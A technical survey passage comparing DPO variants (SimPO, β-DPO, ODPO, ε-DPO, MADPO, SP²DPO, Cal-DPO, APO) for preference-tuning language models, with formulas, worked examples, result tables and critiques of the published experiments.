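At their best settings, DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO had average scores within 0.05 of a point of one another, on a scale where DPO scored 1.6. When the best DPO and SimPO models were compared directly, SimPO's answer scored higher 51.1% of the time and lower 47.5%. DPO's answers averaged 120 tokens, while length-normalised DPO's were 16% shorter and SimPO's 23% shorter. Both methods also stayed closer than DPO to the fine-tuned model, with KL divergences 26% and 21% lower, respectively.

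The methods differed more when they were not run at their best settings. DPO's results fell sharply between its best run and its 75th-percentile run, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the fine-tuned model. Ahrabian and colleagues argue that performance away from the best settings matters more to most users than peak performance, because few can run a broad hyperparameter search. They recommend starting with SimPO, with β at 1.0 or 1.5 and γ near 1.2.

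Some of DPO's apparent fragility may come from the ranges Ahrabian and colleagues searched. They tried β from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO, a fifty-fold range, and from 1.0 to 3.5 for length-normalised DPO. For a 100-token answer, dividing by the length turns the second range into 0.01 to 0.035. DPO's grid therefore included much larger effective values of β, which hold the policy close to the reference model, and lower values worked better in their tests. They say they extended each range until results levelled off or became very erratic, but the share of poor runs still depends on where each range ends. They also used a single model and an older reward model as the judge, so the near-tie may not hold elsewhere.

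### Which of SimPO's changes does the work

SimPO changes three things about DPO: it averages over tokens, removes the reference model and adds γ. Meng and colleagues tested most of the combinations on the two Mistral models, so the effects of the changes can be separated. The results are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Reference model | Averaged | γ | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
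|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | no | no | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with γ | yes | no | yes | 15.2% | 23.0% |
| Length-normalised DPO | yes | yes | no | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| SimPO without averaging | no | no | yes | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | no | yes | no | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO | no | yes | yes | 21.5% | 32.1% |

Averaging matters most. Without it, SimPO loses 9.6 points on Mistral-Base and 13.0 on Mistral-Instruct, and falls well below DPO. Part of averaging's benefit is that it makes up for removing the reference model, which gave DPO a built-in correction for length. The margin γ adds 4.7 points to SimPO in one setting and 1.2 in the other. It doesn't help DPO, probably because the reference model already supplies a margin for each pair.

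The effect of removing the reference model is inconsistent. Length-normalised DPO and SimPO with γ = 0 differ only in whether they use a reference model. Keeping it raised the score by 4.2 points on Mistral-Base and lowered it by 9.2 on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues note that the Mistral-Base pairs have a strong length bias, while the answers in the Mistral-Instruct pairs are similar in length. That explains why length normalisation helped DPO on Mistral-Base, but not why it lowered DPO's score by 5 points on Mistral-Instruct, so uneven tuning could be part of the reason.

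On Mistral-Base, length normalisation alone accounts for nearly all of SimPO's lead over DPO, and the near-tie on Phi-3 also suggests that keeping a reference model needn't make results worse. The main reason to remove it is to save memory and compute, more than to improve quality. Ahrabian and colleagues still prefer length-normalised DPO where drifting from the starting model could damage other abilities, and the developers of Tülu 3, an open family of models, later chose it too. SimPO's advantage is less settled, because its rank against other methods reversed with model size in a later comparison.

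## β-DPO and a penalty strength that changes during training (July 2024)

DPO uses a single β for every preference pair. Wu and colleagues argued that β should be low when the two answers in a pair are close in quality and high when they are far apart. Their method, β-DPO, recalculates β for every batch of pairs. They also tried giving each pair its own β, but this made the models worse. Several later papers have tried to make per-pair adjustment work.

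### Close pairs and far-apart pairs

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models on three versions of Anthropic's dialogue data. They used the original pairs as the close ones. For the far-apart version, they kept each chosen answer and replaced the rejected one with an answer from a fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, which was usually much worse. The third version mixed the two in equal parts. On the close pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. Raising β tended to help on the far-apart pairs.

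The paper's explanation is that close pairs contain fine distinctions, so the policy should be free to move far to learn them. The answers in far-apart pairs are easy to distinguish, and a low β lets the policy overfit to them. The test doesn't isolate quality, though, because replacing the rejected answer also changes its source. The new rejected answers came from the same family of models as the policy, so training on them lowers the probability of the policy's own typical answers. That could do harm regardless of the gap in quality.

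Xiao and colleagues' work on choosing pairs supports only half of the explanation. Their models did badly on the most extreme pairs, but also on pairs whose answers were nearly alike.

### The rule and the filter

For each pair, β-DPO takes DPO's margin, M, calculated with a base value β₀ that is usually 0.1. The rule for a batch is

β_batch = β₀ · ( 1 + α · ( mean(M) − M₀ ) )

M₀ is a threshold, and α sets how strongly β responds to the batch's mean margin. Suppose β₀ is 0.1, α is 0.6 and M₀ is 0.5. A batch with a mean margin of 1.0 gets a β of 0.1 × (1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.13, and a batch with a mean margin of 0 gets 0.07. Setting α to zero gives ordinary DPO.

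The threshold is a moving average of the batch means:

M₀ ← 0.9 · M₀ + 0.1 · mean(M)

A batch mean of 1.0 would move a threshold of 0.5 to 0.55. Margins grow during training, so the rule compares each batch with recent ones.

A filter then limits the influence of outliers. It keeps 80% of each batch, or 51 pairs out of 64, drawing them at random with weights proportional to

exp( −(M − M₀)² / (2s²) )

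where s is a moving estimate of the margins' standard deviation. A pair two standard deviations from the threshold has 14% of the weight of a pair exactly on it. The filter therefore tends to drop pairs with very high margins, which have little left to teach, and pairs with very negative ones, which may have the wrong label. Some other methods filter with a separate reward model, whereas this one uses only numbers that DPO already calculates.

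### What a lower β does to an update

A low β lets the policy end up further from the reference model, but it doesn't make each step larger. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, separate two effects of β on the gradient. With h for the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, the force pushing the two answers apart is

β · σ( −β · h )

A larger β multiplies the force directly, but it also makes the second factor shrink sooner as the answers separate. The first effect is stronger until the margin, β · h, reaches about 1.28.

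In the example above, lowering β to 0.07 reduces the force on a pair with a margin of 0 from 0.05 to 0.035. Raising β to 0.13 increases the force on a pair with a margin of 1.0 only from 0.027 to 0.028. Wu and colleagues say that a lower β allows more assertive updates on close pairs, but in any single step it reduces the force on those pairs. The policy could still move further on them over a long run, because the force lasts longer when β is low.

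### Results

The table gives win rates on Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-4 comparing each model's answers with the dataset's chosen ones.

| Method | Pythia 410M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.19% | 42.78% | 51.51% |
| DPO with dynamic β only | 27.15% | 43.51% | 55.19% |
| β-DPO (dynamic β and filter) | 30.18% | 48.67% | 57.07% |

β-DPO beat DPO by 4.0, 5.9 and 5.6 points. On the smallest model most of this came from the filter, which added 2.8 points by itself, while dynamic β added 1.0. On the largest, the filter added 1.9 and dynamic β 3.7. Wu and colleagues suggest that small models need cleaner data because they have less capacity. In a separate search, the best share of pairs to drop was 50% for the 410M model and 30% for the 2.8B one.

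β-DPO also coped better with random sampling. On Reddit summaries, DPO's win rate fell to 25% as the sampling temperature rose from 0 to 1, while β-DPO still won 54%.

On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-Instruct from 40.44% to 43.38% and that of Mistral-Instruct from 20.98% to 23.56%. Mistral's raw win rate fell from 21.60% to 20.42%, so its improvement depends entirely on the length correction. The DPO baseline for Mistral also looks weak. Wu and colleagues say they used the SimPO paper's settings, but Meng and colleagues reported 26.8% for ordinary DPO in that paper, about three points higher than β-DPO's score.

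A test of the threshold casts some doubt on the published formula. Fixed thresholds between 0 and 10 gave win rates from about 53% to 57%. A threshold of 10 did best, at 56.75%, close to the moving average's 57.07%. But with that threshold and α at 0.6, the formula makes β negative for any batch with a mean margin below 8.3, which should be nearly all of them. A negative β reverses the training signal, so the model should have performed terribly. The experiments presumably limited β in a way the formula omits.

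### One β per batch or one per pair

The obvious way to fit β to each pair is to apply the rule to that pair's own margin. Wu and colleagues compared the two designs on data with different shares of far-apart pairs.

| Method | 10% far apart | 40% far apart |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.17% | 29.15% |
| β set per pair | 49.18% | 16.82% |
| β set per batch | 57.68% | 34.92% |

At 40%, the per-pair version's win rate was over 12 points lower than ordinary DPO's. The per-batch version did better than either, but its win rate had still fallen by almost 23 points. The table has no result for DPO with a larger fixed β, which should help on far-apart pairs according to Wu and colleagues' finding.

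Wu and colleagues blame outliers. They found that the per-pair version widened the spread of margins, and suggest that it gave some pairs an extremely high or low β. With the values used above, for example, a pair with a margin of −2 would get a β of −0.05. Training would then make the chosen answer less likely relative to the rejected one, making the margin more negative and lowering β further.

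Averaging over a batch removes this danger, but it also removes most of the adjustment. Suppose margins have a standard deviation of 2. A pair one standard deviation below the threshold would get a β of −0.02, and a pair one standard deviation above it would get 0.22. The mean of 64 such margins has a standard deviation of only 0.25, so most batches would get a β between 0.085 and 0.115. Random batches from one dataset all contain roughly the same mixture of close and far-apart pairs, and every pair in a batch gets the same β. Rho (2025) makes a similar objection in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, calling the shared β a compromise for batches with mixed margins. The batch rule therefore seems unlikely to provide much of the adjustment that the original observation suggests is needed, and its benefits may have another cause.

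The per-pair rule didn't work even with a better estimate of the gap. Wu and colleagues measured the gap with ArmoRM, a separate reward model, and applied the rule to SimPO, which had a length-controlled win rate of 53.70%. The win rate fell to 49.05% with a β for each pair and was 54.86% with a β for each batch.

### Informative pairs or wrong labels

Wu and colleagues describe close pairs as high-quality and informative. But in another experiment, they found that removing the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients from each batch worked better than removing those with the smallest gradients or some from each end. They say the pairs with the largest gradients have the smallest differences between the two answers and are particularly prone to flipped labels. Giving the policy more freedom to fit the most informative pairs is risky if those pairs are also the most likely to be mislabeled.

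Part of the contradiction comes from the word "smallest". DPO gives the most weight to pairs with negative margins, where the policy disagrees with the label, so those pairs tend to have the largest gradients. Many of those labels are plausibly wrong, but β-DPO's rule doesn't distinguish these pairs from close ones, whose margins are near 0. Unless the filter removes it first, a pair with a margin of −2 lowers the batch's β more than a pair with a margin of 0 does, as if it were especially informative.

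The rest of the contradiction is real. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose an answer whose reward is 0.2 lower 45% of the time, so the labels on truly close pairs are nearly random. The margin is also a poor measure of how close two answers are, because every margin is zero at the start of training and later margins depend on what the policy has learned.

### Changing the target instead of β

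An older approach leaves β alone and asks for a wider margin on pairs that are further apart. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) proposed this method, ODPO, in February 2024, five months before β-DPO. The loss for one pair, as the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* gives it, is

L_ODPO = −log σ( M − Δ ), where Δ = α · f( score(y_w) − score(y_l) )

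Here f is any increasing function, and the scores come from people or a reward model. The offset restores information that a plain preference label discards. A pair with a margin of 0 and an offset of 1 has a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.5, so training gives more weight to pairs with a clear difference in score. On summaries that people had rated on a scale, ODPO had a higher average win rate than DPO.

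*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), which shares at least two authors with the β-DPO paper, treats close pairs as probable noise. Its method, γ-PO, gives each pair its own target margin γ and recalculates the targets during training. It lowers the targets most where the policy's margin is small, and a penalty limits how widely they spread. The paper also reports new tests of β-DPO on four instruction-tuned models.

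| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled): DPO | β-DPO | γ-DPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | β-DPO | γ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.8% | 48.2% | 47.8% | 32.7% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5% | 23.3% | 23.8% | 17.1% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.8% | 68.0% | 70.6% | 60.3% | 61.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.3% | 32.4% | 34.4% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.4% |

β-DPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is between 0.1 and 1.4 points here, about one standard error at most. It did better on Arena-Hard with Llama and Qwen. When the experimenters flipped 20% of the labels and applied both methods to SimPO, the β version averaged 24.4% across the benchmarks, the γ version 24.7% and plain SimPO 23.1%. The two papers disagree about whether close pairs are valuable, but their methods did about equally well on noisy data. This is less surprising given that both reduce the immediate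 force on close pairs.

Other methods use different information to set the target. *AlphaDPO* (2024) derives each pair's target from the policy's and reference model's probabilities. Strengthening the adjustment kept raising its AlpacaEval 2 score but eventually lowered its Arena-Hard score. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) learns targets from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, because people use numerical scales inconsistently. One way of sampling these judgements made the model better at ranking answers but worse at writing them.

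### Per-pair β after β-DPO

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed ε-DPO, which gives each pair its own β but changes it only in small steps. For each pair, the method estimates how the policy would differ if β were β/(1 + ε) or β/(1 − ε), where ε is a small number. It does this by mixing the scores that the policy and the reference model give to each possible next token, f_π and f_ref, which DPO computes anyway:

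Lower β: (1 + ε) · f_π − ε · f_ref

Higher β: (1 − ε) · f_π + ε · f_ref

A pair uses the lower β if the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's rises steadily as β falls, and the higher β if it rises steadily as β increases. Otherwise, β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.

On average, pairs that moved to a higher β had smaller margins than pairs that moved to a lower one, the reverse of β-DPO's rule. Lee and colleagues suspect that Wu and colleagues' per-pair version failed because it gave too little weight to pairs on which the policy was unsure, and because implicit rewards don't always reflect quality.

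On Llama-3-Instruct, ε-DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 46.4%, compared with 43.4% for β-DPO and 40.3% for DPO. Both baseline figures came from earlier papers. On Mistral-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 35.6% for ε-DPO and 26.8% for DPO, but the gap on Arena-Hard was smaller, with 17.2% for ε-DPO and 16.3% for DPO.

ε-DPO's steps can't make β negative or let one outlier change it drastically. But they also leave little difference between pairs. If ε is 0.01, the highest and lowest β in a batch differ by 2%. The starting value can drift much further, since 100 steps in which every pair chose the lower β would take it from 0.1 to 0.037. ε-DPO's gains may therefore come mainly from a β that changes for all pairs over the course of training.

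Rho's method, MADPO, keeps β fixed and weights each pair's loss instead. It first trains a reward model. With h now standing for the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, the weight is

w = σ( c · h ) / σ( h )

where c is above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for far-apart ones. Suppose c is 4. A close pair with h = 1 gets a weight of 1.34, but one with h = −1 gets 0.07. MADPO thus nearly ignores close pairs whose label contradicts the reward model. Rho criticises β-DPO's filter for discarding useful data, yet some of MADPO's own success may come from this hidden filter.

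With Qwen 2.5 7B on Reddit summaries, MADPO's wins exceeded its losses by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO and by 2 to 11 against β-DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. Amplifying close pairs produced most of the improvement. In a stress test, Rho flipped 30% of the labels, all on pairs with large gaps, and switched off the usual limits on gradient size. Training stayed stable because the weight returns to 1 when the reward model's scores strongly contradict a label. Without that safeguard, gradients grew by orders of magnitude. However, the safeguard also gives full weight to some of the labels most likely to be wrong.

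A control experiment by He and colleagues provides the best evidence on whether a separate β for each pair is inherently unstable. Their method, SP²DPO, sets every β before training. Three language models rate how large the difference between two answers is and how confident they are in the label, both from 0 to 1. The product of the two ratings determines where β falls between 0.03 and 0.3. For example, a difference of 0.8 with a confidence of 0.5 gives a β of 0.138. For the control, He and colleagues gave each pair a random β from the same range.

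| Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.81% | 38.96% | 30.65% |
| Random β for each pair | 6.02% | 39.35% | 32.02% |
| SP²DPO, default version | 6.82% | 41.02% | 34.19% |
| DPO, best of three β values | 7.45% | 41.08% | 34.80% |

Even random β values spread over a tenfold range didn't make the models worse than they were before training. The collapse that Wu and colleagues saw therefore probably came from their rule, which ties β to a margin that training keeps changing, or from their unusual data. Fixing β in advance or limiting its steps seems to avoid the problem, although He and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, not on mixtures like those Wu and colleagues used.

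Per-pair β isn't clearly worthwhile even in methods that avoid the instability. SP²DPO's default version scored slightly below tuned DPO on all three models. Its best version, which He and colleagues chose from many by test score, beat DPO by 0.1 points on Qwen and 1.1 on Gemma but lost on Llama and Mistral 7B. Researchers also haven't settled which pairs deserve more weight, since SP²DPO gives the most to pairs with clear differences and MADPO to pairs with subtle ones.

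More recent work tries to make the choice of β matter less. *AdaDPO* (2026) rebalances the gradient and reports stable training over a wide range of β values. It reports no significant advantage over DPO on Arena-Hard, and scores of 8.03 and 8.01 out of 10 on MT-Bench. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) caps the margin, and the cap is lower when the reference model is less certain. With ordinary DPO, cutting β from 0.20 to 0.05 raised the number of confident false answers from 1,595 to 1,701 across 22,267 queries. With the cap, changing β made no difference.

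## Cal-DPO and preferred answers that become less likely (December 2024)

DPO can lower its loss while making the chosen answers less likely, as in state B of the running example, where the chosen answer's log-ratio is −5 and the rejected answer's is −20. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024; not the Xiao and colleagues who studied which answer to reject) saw this when they used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback. The margin kept growing while the chosen answers' implicit reward fell below zero. The same happened on Reddit summaries. Their method, Cal-DPO, gives each answer's log-ratio its own target. Other groups had noticed the problem earlier in 2024 and proposed simpler fixes.

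### Why the chosen answer can fall

DPO's loss allows the fall because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. That doesn't explain why the fall happens, though, since every update pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with equal weight. The cause is that both pushes act on the same parameters. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, a small training step changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to

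‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

The first term is the effect of pushing the chosen answer up, and the second is the side effect of pushing the rejected one down. If g_w has length 1, g_l has length 3 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the rejected answer's by 1.5 − 9 = −7.5. The margin grows even though both answers become less likely.

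The chosen answer becomes less likely when its gradient points in a similar direction to the rejected answer's and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. This is likely to happen with two solutions to a maths problem that share most of their steps. Their common opening adds the same amount to both log-probabilities and cancels out of the loss, so the loss does not stop the opening from becoming less likely. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers can make the fall worse, because an answer that is already very likely has a small gradient and little room to rise. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) saw a steeper fall in models that had been fine-tuned this way.

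Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, instead differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities themselves. They find that the rejected answer's gradient is π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) times the chosen answer's. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit and the chosen answer's vanishes. They conclude that DPO gradually stops improving the chosen answers and only suppresses the rejected ones.

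This asymmetry arises partly from measuring changes in absolute rather than relative terms. If the chosen answer is 1,000 times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is 1,000 times as sensitive to a fixed change in the rejected answer's probability as to the same change in the chosen answer's, but a 1% change in either probability affects the loss equally. The more important step in their argument is that the two answers share tokens and patterns, so their probabilities fall together. They demonstrated this with a small network that chose among ten responses to four prompts. Chosen and rejected responses each started with a probability of 0.12. The chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost it to two responses that never appeared in the preference data.

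### From No to Yes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and examine where the lost probability goes. They trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained. These figures are averages over ten prompts. The effect therefore doesn't require long answers or large datasets.

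A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying a vector for that token with a vector for the text so far. Suppose these vectors have only one dimension, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector by −1 − (−2) = 1. The score of "Never" then falls by 2, the score of "No" falls by 1, and the score of "Yes" rises by 2. Training also adjusts the token vectors in a way that makes "No" more likely, so whether its probability rises or falls depends on which effect is stronger.

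For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). With H_w and H_l for the sums of the network's internal vectors over the chosen and rejected answers,

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The CHES score has the same form as the expression for the chosen answer's change, with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the chosen answer will become less likely. When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in score, the ranking of the groups by CHES matched their ranking by how far the chosen answers' likelihood fell. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen answers became more likely. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer, which adds more terms to H_l. The number of edits between the two answers, which the DPO-Positive paper had suggested as the cause, predicted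 almost none of the fall.

In one experiment, they tried to train models to refuse unsafe requests more often. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better than other answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on test prompts. The models had written the answers themselves, so on-policy data doesn't prevent the problem, although Yan and colleagues expect it to delay the decline.

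Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again, so the remedy requires discarding at least 85% of the data. Razin and colleagues also point out that DPO has improved many general-purpose models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless, as when the probability moves to an equally good paraphrase.

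### DPO-Positive and the added likelihood term

The *Smaug* paper (Pal and colleagues) introduced DPO-Positive in February 2024. This method subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. The penalty applies in state B but not in state A, where the chosen answer's log-ratio is +1.

Pang and colleagues instead added the fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer, an approach that Meta later used for Llama 3:

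L = L_DPO − (α/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x)

They started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, sampled up to 30 solutions to each problem, then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They set α to 1. The table gives accuracy after one round of training.

| Method | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | Science questions (ARC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
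| Fine-tuning on the chosen answers | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |

Further rounds raised the GSM8K score to 81.6%. Without the extra term, the chosen answers lost probability on GSM8K. With it, they gained.

The term is weaker than it looks because it averages over tokens. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and an average log-probability of −0.5 under the reference model, the term is 0.495 in state A and 0.525 in state B. Adding DPO's loss gives totals of 1.09 and 0.73, so state B still has the lower loss. The term probably helps because its force doesn't fade as the margin grows. For this answer, it pushes the log-probability up with a constant force of 0.005, while DPO's force starts at 0.05 and drops below 0.005 once the margin passes about 2.9.

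Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is needed when the answers come from other models. In the Cal-DPO paper's tests on public summarisation and dialogue data, adding the term made DPO slightly worse. It also prevented the drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but filtering the pairs helped more. The term remains in use. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training with it outperformed plain DPO.

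### The Cal-DPO loss

Xiao and colleagues call an implicit reward calibrated if, for every prompt and answer in the data,

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = r(x, y) / β

where r is the true reward. Preference pairs don't contain true rewards, so they assign ½ to every chosen answer and −½ to every rejected one. With a for the chosen answer's log-ratio and b for the rejected answer's, the loss for one pair is

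L_Cal-DPO = −log σ( a − b ) + ( a − 1/(2β) )² + ( b + 1/(2β) )²

The first term is DPO's loss without β. The other two pull the log-ratios towards 1/(2β) and −1/(2β), which are 5 and −5 when β is 0.1.

| Loss (β = 0.1) | Untrained | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.201 |
| IPO | 25 | 9 | 100 |
| Cal-DPO, calibration terms | 50 | 32 | 325 |
| Cal-DPO, total | 50.7 | 32.1 | 325.0 |

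IPO also prefers state A, but log-ratios of −50 and −55, which satisfy IPO perfectly, have a Cal-DPO loss of 5,525. Rearranging the calibration terms shows where the difference comes from:

½ · ( a − b − 1/β )² + ½ · ( a + b )²

The first part is half of IPO's loss with β halved. The second part adds a penalty when the two log-ratios don't sum to zero, which pushes the chosen answer's log-probability to rise as much as the rejected answer's falls. In state B, the second part accounts for 312.5 of the 325.

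### Ground truth and the role of β

Cal-DPO's calibration targets aren't strictly ground truth, because preferences depend only on differences between rewards and can't determine their absolute values. The targets also omit the partition function Z(x). Under RLHF's exact solution, the log-ratio is r/β − log Z(x), which equals Cal-DPO's target only when Z(x) is 1.

The fixed difference of 1 between the two rewards is also an assumption. Under Bradley-Terry, it means people would choose the better answer 73% of the time, however much better it is. Even if this were true of every pair, the loss wouldn't recover the assumed rewards. Over many labels, the better answer would have a target of 5 in 73% of cases and −5 in the rest, so its log-ratio would settle a little above 2 instead of at 5. UltraFeedback has GPT-4 scores that could replace the fixed targets, but the loss for preference pairs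 ignores them.

Xiao and colleagues also describe Cal-DPO as needing no additional hyperparameters. The formula has no symbols for any, but fixing the weight of the calibration terms at 1 is itself a choice, and they searched five values of β between 0.001 and 0.1. They report using 0.001, for which the targets are ±500. An untrained policy then has a calibration loss of 500,000 and a preference loss of 0.69, so the preference term hardly matters.

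Targets that large are also mostly out of reach. If the reference model gives an answer a log-probability of −100, its log-ratio can't exceed 100 even if the policy becomes certain to write it. At this setting, Cal-DPO raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones with nearly constant strength throughout training. This is close to the unlikelihood training that ruined summaries in the original DPO paper, but with a weak pull back towards the reference model. Cal-DPO evidently worked better, but matching the target rewards can't be the reason if the policy never gets near them.

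The paper also claims to prove that its loss, in an idealised form, is an upper bound on the divergence that RLHF minimises. The bound fails because the proof replaces a sum over all answers with a smaller quantity, an average weighted by the reference model. Suppose there are only two possible answers, both with zero reward. The reference model gives one of them a probability of one in a million, and the policy gives each 50%. The divergence is then 6.2, but the supposed upper bound is 1.2. This kind of case matters most for falling likelihoods, because the policy has moved probability to an answer the reference model almost never gives.

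### Cal-DPO's results

The main test trained the Zephyr model on UltraFeedback, then measured reasoning and instruction following (IFEval) on standard benchmarks.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.13 | 2.04 | 3.21 | 58.28 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 1.36 | 10.49 | 61.26 |
| IPO | 27.14 | 1.25 | 11.52 | 60.84 |
| SLiC | 33.74 | 1.38 | 12.45 | 55.38 |
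| CPO | 33.06 | 2.15 | 13.32 | 57.00 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.87 | 2.42 | 21.72 | 63.23 |

DPO lowered the model's GSM8K score by 6 points and Cal-DPO raised it by almost 7. SLiC and CPO, which adds a likelihood term to a preference loss, came within 2 points of Cal-DPO on that test. The paper highlights a 12.5% relative gain on MATH, which is 0.27 percentage points, or about 14 problems if the test used all 5,000. The gain on IFEval is much more convincing. The paper reports no results on these benchmarks for Cal-DPO's closest rivals, DPO-Positive and DPO with the likelihood term.

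They do appear in the tests on human preference data, which used Pythia 2.8B with GPT-4 as the judge. These are win rates against the datasets' chosen answers.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.58% | 59.35% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 55.26% | 55.28% |
| DPO-Positive | 58.82% | 57.91% |
| CPO | 58.89% | 63.39% |
| Cal-DPO | 59.37% | 64.61% |

Cal-DPO leads CPO by 0.5 points on summaries and 1.2 on dialogue, and the paper gives no error bars. The paper's text claims win rates of at least 60%, but the rate on summaries is slightly lower. On film reviews, Cal-DPO's average reward was 0.645, compared with 0.632 for DPO-Positive and 0.617 for DPO. Adding the calibration terms to IPO and SLiC improved both on dialogue. The experiments support controlling the chosen answer's likelihood, but they show only a small advantage for Cal-DPO over the better alternatives.

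### When the chosen answer should become less likely

Raising the chosen answer's probability helps only if that answer is better than what the model would otherwise write. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model whose answers would usually score 9 out of 10, trained on chosen answers that score 8 and rejected answers that score 6. Imitating the chosen answers would make this model worse. Models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback. Cal-DPO's experiments started from less capable models, which had more to gain from imitation.

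Anchored preference optimization (APO) therefore has two versions. With r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards, including β, the losses are

L_APO-zero = −σ( r_w ) + σ( r_l )

L_APO-down = σ( r_w ) − σ( r_w − r_l )

APO-zero is meant for chosen answers that are better than the model's own. It raises the probability of the chosen answer and independently lowers that of the rejected one. In state B, DPO gives both changes a weight of 0.182, while APO-zero gives 0.235 to raising the chosen answer and 0.105 to lowering the rejected one. APO-down is meant for chosen answers that are worse than the model's own. It lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers that of the rejected one more.

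D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of preference pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts. In one set, called CLAIR, the rejected answer was the model's own and the chosen answer was GPT-4 Turbo's light revision of it. The table gives the change in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

| Source of the chosen answers | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
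|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker | +1.10 | +0.80 | +2.70 |
| The model itself | +4.00 | +4.65 | +3.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revisions (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +7.65 | −1.05 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answers | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

As predicted, which version of APO did better depended on the quality of the chosen answers, except in the last row, where plain fine-tuning gained 2.45 points and every preference method did badly. These figures overstate every method's performance because they come from the best of 18 checkpoints, selected by benchmark score. They also depend on the benchmark's questions. On a later edition, APO-zero's lead over DPO on the CLAIR pairs shrank from 7.1 points to 0.9.

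Razin and colleagues advised using clearly distinct pairs, yet CLAIR succeeded even though its answers had the highest word overlap of the four sets. These findings may be compatible, because word-level similarity predicted displacement poorly in Razin and colleagues' tests, and DPO gained little from CLAIR on the first edition. Light revisions may work best with a loss that keeps the chosen answer from becoming less likely. Hugging Face later used APO for its SmolLM3 model.

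### Three meanings of calibration

In machine learning, calibration usually refers to confidence. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, for example. In SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), calibrating means making the better answer more likely than the worse one by a set amount. In Cal-DPO, it means giving each log-ratio a particular value.

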